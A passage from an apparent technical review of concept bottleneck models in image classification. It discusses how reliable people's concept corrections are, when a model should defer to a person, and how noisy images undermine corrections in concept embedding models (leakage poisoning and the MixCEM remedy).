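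0.25 · 43.7 = 10.9 percentage points

and bring accuracy to about 67%, compared with 60.3% after correcting a tenth of the attributes.

In practice, a person would also apply corrections to some photographs that the classifier had already got right. The 4-point gain on birds would disappear if these corrections made 7.1% of the right answers wrong (4.0 / 56.3). For the hybrid, 4.4% would be enough. An experiment could measure this effect by applying the same corrections to every query and comparing them with moves towards a randomly chosen prototype.

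### How reliable are people's corrections?

*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* reports an online experiment in which people supplied the concept values. The experiment used only images whose true concept labels led to the same class as the model's output, so a person who judged every concept correctly would always have reached that class. The participants' judgements led to it only about 64% of the time, whether they judged 8 concepts or 32. Choosing at random would have given 25%.

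Recognition errors therefore changed the result for more than a third of the images, even with a short list. The participants weren't specialists, and the images showed scenes instead of birds, so an ornithologist might do much better. Still, a person may not be more reliable than the network. With eight concepts, participants recognised 71.7% of those present, while Zarei and Komeili's attribute predictor detected 78.8% of the attributes present in photographs of new bird species. These figures come from different tasks, so they don't show that the network is better, but they do make it unrealistic to assume that people's corrections would be perfect.

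A person also has to notice a mistake before correcting it. The online experiment can't show whether concept explanations help people notice mistakes, because participants had to guess the model's output, not judge whether it was correct. A suitable test would mix right and wrong decisions, show them with and without concepts, and count both the mistakes people catch and the right answers they reject. Some of the wrong decisions would need plausible explanations, since a list of features that fits the photograph may make people more confident in a wrong answer.

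The human evidence on phrases from language models concerns the quality of the descriptions. When Yang, Yin and colleagues had people check 100 of VRL's phrases, the share that passed ranged from 85% for manzanitas to 100% for wrasses and wild ryes. The classifier tended to give lower weights to irrelevant or invented features.

Good descriptions make corrections possible, but that study didn't test how changing an answer affects the decision. VRL would face some of the same difficulties as the attribute classifier. Its final classifier learns from the multimodal model's answers about the training images, including consistent mistakes, so a true answer about the query image could mislead it. A person also can't correct the answer to a two-way question if the photograph shows neither option.

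### Deciding when to ask a person

If people also make mistakes, a system should defer to a person only when that person is likely to do better. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* applies this rule to each concept separately and to the final class. The model should defer only if its chance of being wrong exceeds the person's by more than λ, the penalty for deferring. This resembles the rule for decision trees that defer to a black box.

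For the bird experiments, the researchers simulated fallible people by drawing concept answers according to how uncertain CUB's annotators had said they were, but these simulated people always knew the species. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%, and querying them about concepts brought no advantage over querying them only about the species. For one photograph of a sparrow, the model queried five of the 112 concepts, which concerned parts that were hard to see, such as a back out of view and underparts behind blades of grass. The answers corrected the prediction, but a real person looking at the same photograph may not be able to see those parts either.

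Correcting concepts also can't make up for a concept that isn't on the list. In a test with ten everyday classes and 16 concepts, the list didn't distinguish deer from cats. The class answers came from real annotators, while the concept answers were assumed to be perfect. With no penalty for questions (λ = 0), accuracy was 90.7% when the model could receive only concept answers, 91.9% when it could receive only class answers, and 98.4% when it could receive both. At the highest penalty, accuracy was 82.9%.

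Like a gate, a few-shot model would have to learn from the base classes when to request a person's input. It would probably overestimate its accuracy on new species and so request input too rarely. In a 5-way episode, a person who can see the five labelled photographs could also simply say which one the query matches, so asking about attributes makes sense mainly when people can judge an attribute more reliably than the species.

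### When the images change

Corrections would be especially useful for poor photographs, where a person can still recognise features that the network misses. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* by adding random black and white specks to test images. They compared ordinary concept bottlenecks with models that let other information reach the final prediction, including the concept embedding model, which represents each concept as a vector computed from the image.

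On CIFAR-10, the ordinary bottleneck reached 89.3% accuracy on both clean and noisy images once all concepts were set to their correct values. The concept embedding model reached 90.6% on clean images but only 75.3% on noisy ones. In the ordinary bottleneck, a correction replaces the predicted value with a constant, so after enough corrections nothing from the noisy image remains in the concept values. In the embedding model, correcting "has wings" selects the vector for wings being present, but the network computes that vector from the noisy image. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning, because the extra information that normally helps the model now harms it.

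Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each vector into a fixed part gᵢ, which is the same for all images, and a part rᵢ(x) computed from the image:

eᵢ = gᵢ + (1 − H(pᵢ)) · rᵢ(x)

H(pᵢ) measures how uncertain the network is about concept i, on a scale from 0 to 1. At a predicted probability of 0.5, H is 1 and the image-dependent part disappears. At 0.9, H is 0.47 and about half of that part remains. This works because noisy images usually make the network less certain. If the network stayed confident about a distorted image, the harmful information would remain.

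On animal images with only a tenth of the attributes available, correcting all of those attributes raised MixCEM's accuracy on noisy images from 16.7% to 83.7%. With the same corrections, its accuracy on clean images was 98.0%, so noise still lowered accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also point out that a person can't correct a concept that the noise has made unrecognisable.

These experiments used full training sets, but Zarei and Komeili's few-shot hybrid has the same weakness. Correcting its named attributes doesn't change the unknown ones, which the network computed from a noisy query. If the hybrid used only named attributes, correcting every selected attribute would remove the query's noise from the decision, because each of the query's values would then come from a prototype. Noise in the support photographs would remain, and in a 1-shot episode each prototype depends on a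 single photograph. Replacing a poor support photograph would help every query in the episode, while correcting attributes helps one query at a time.
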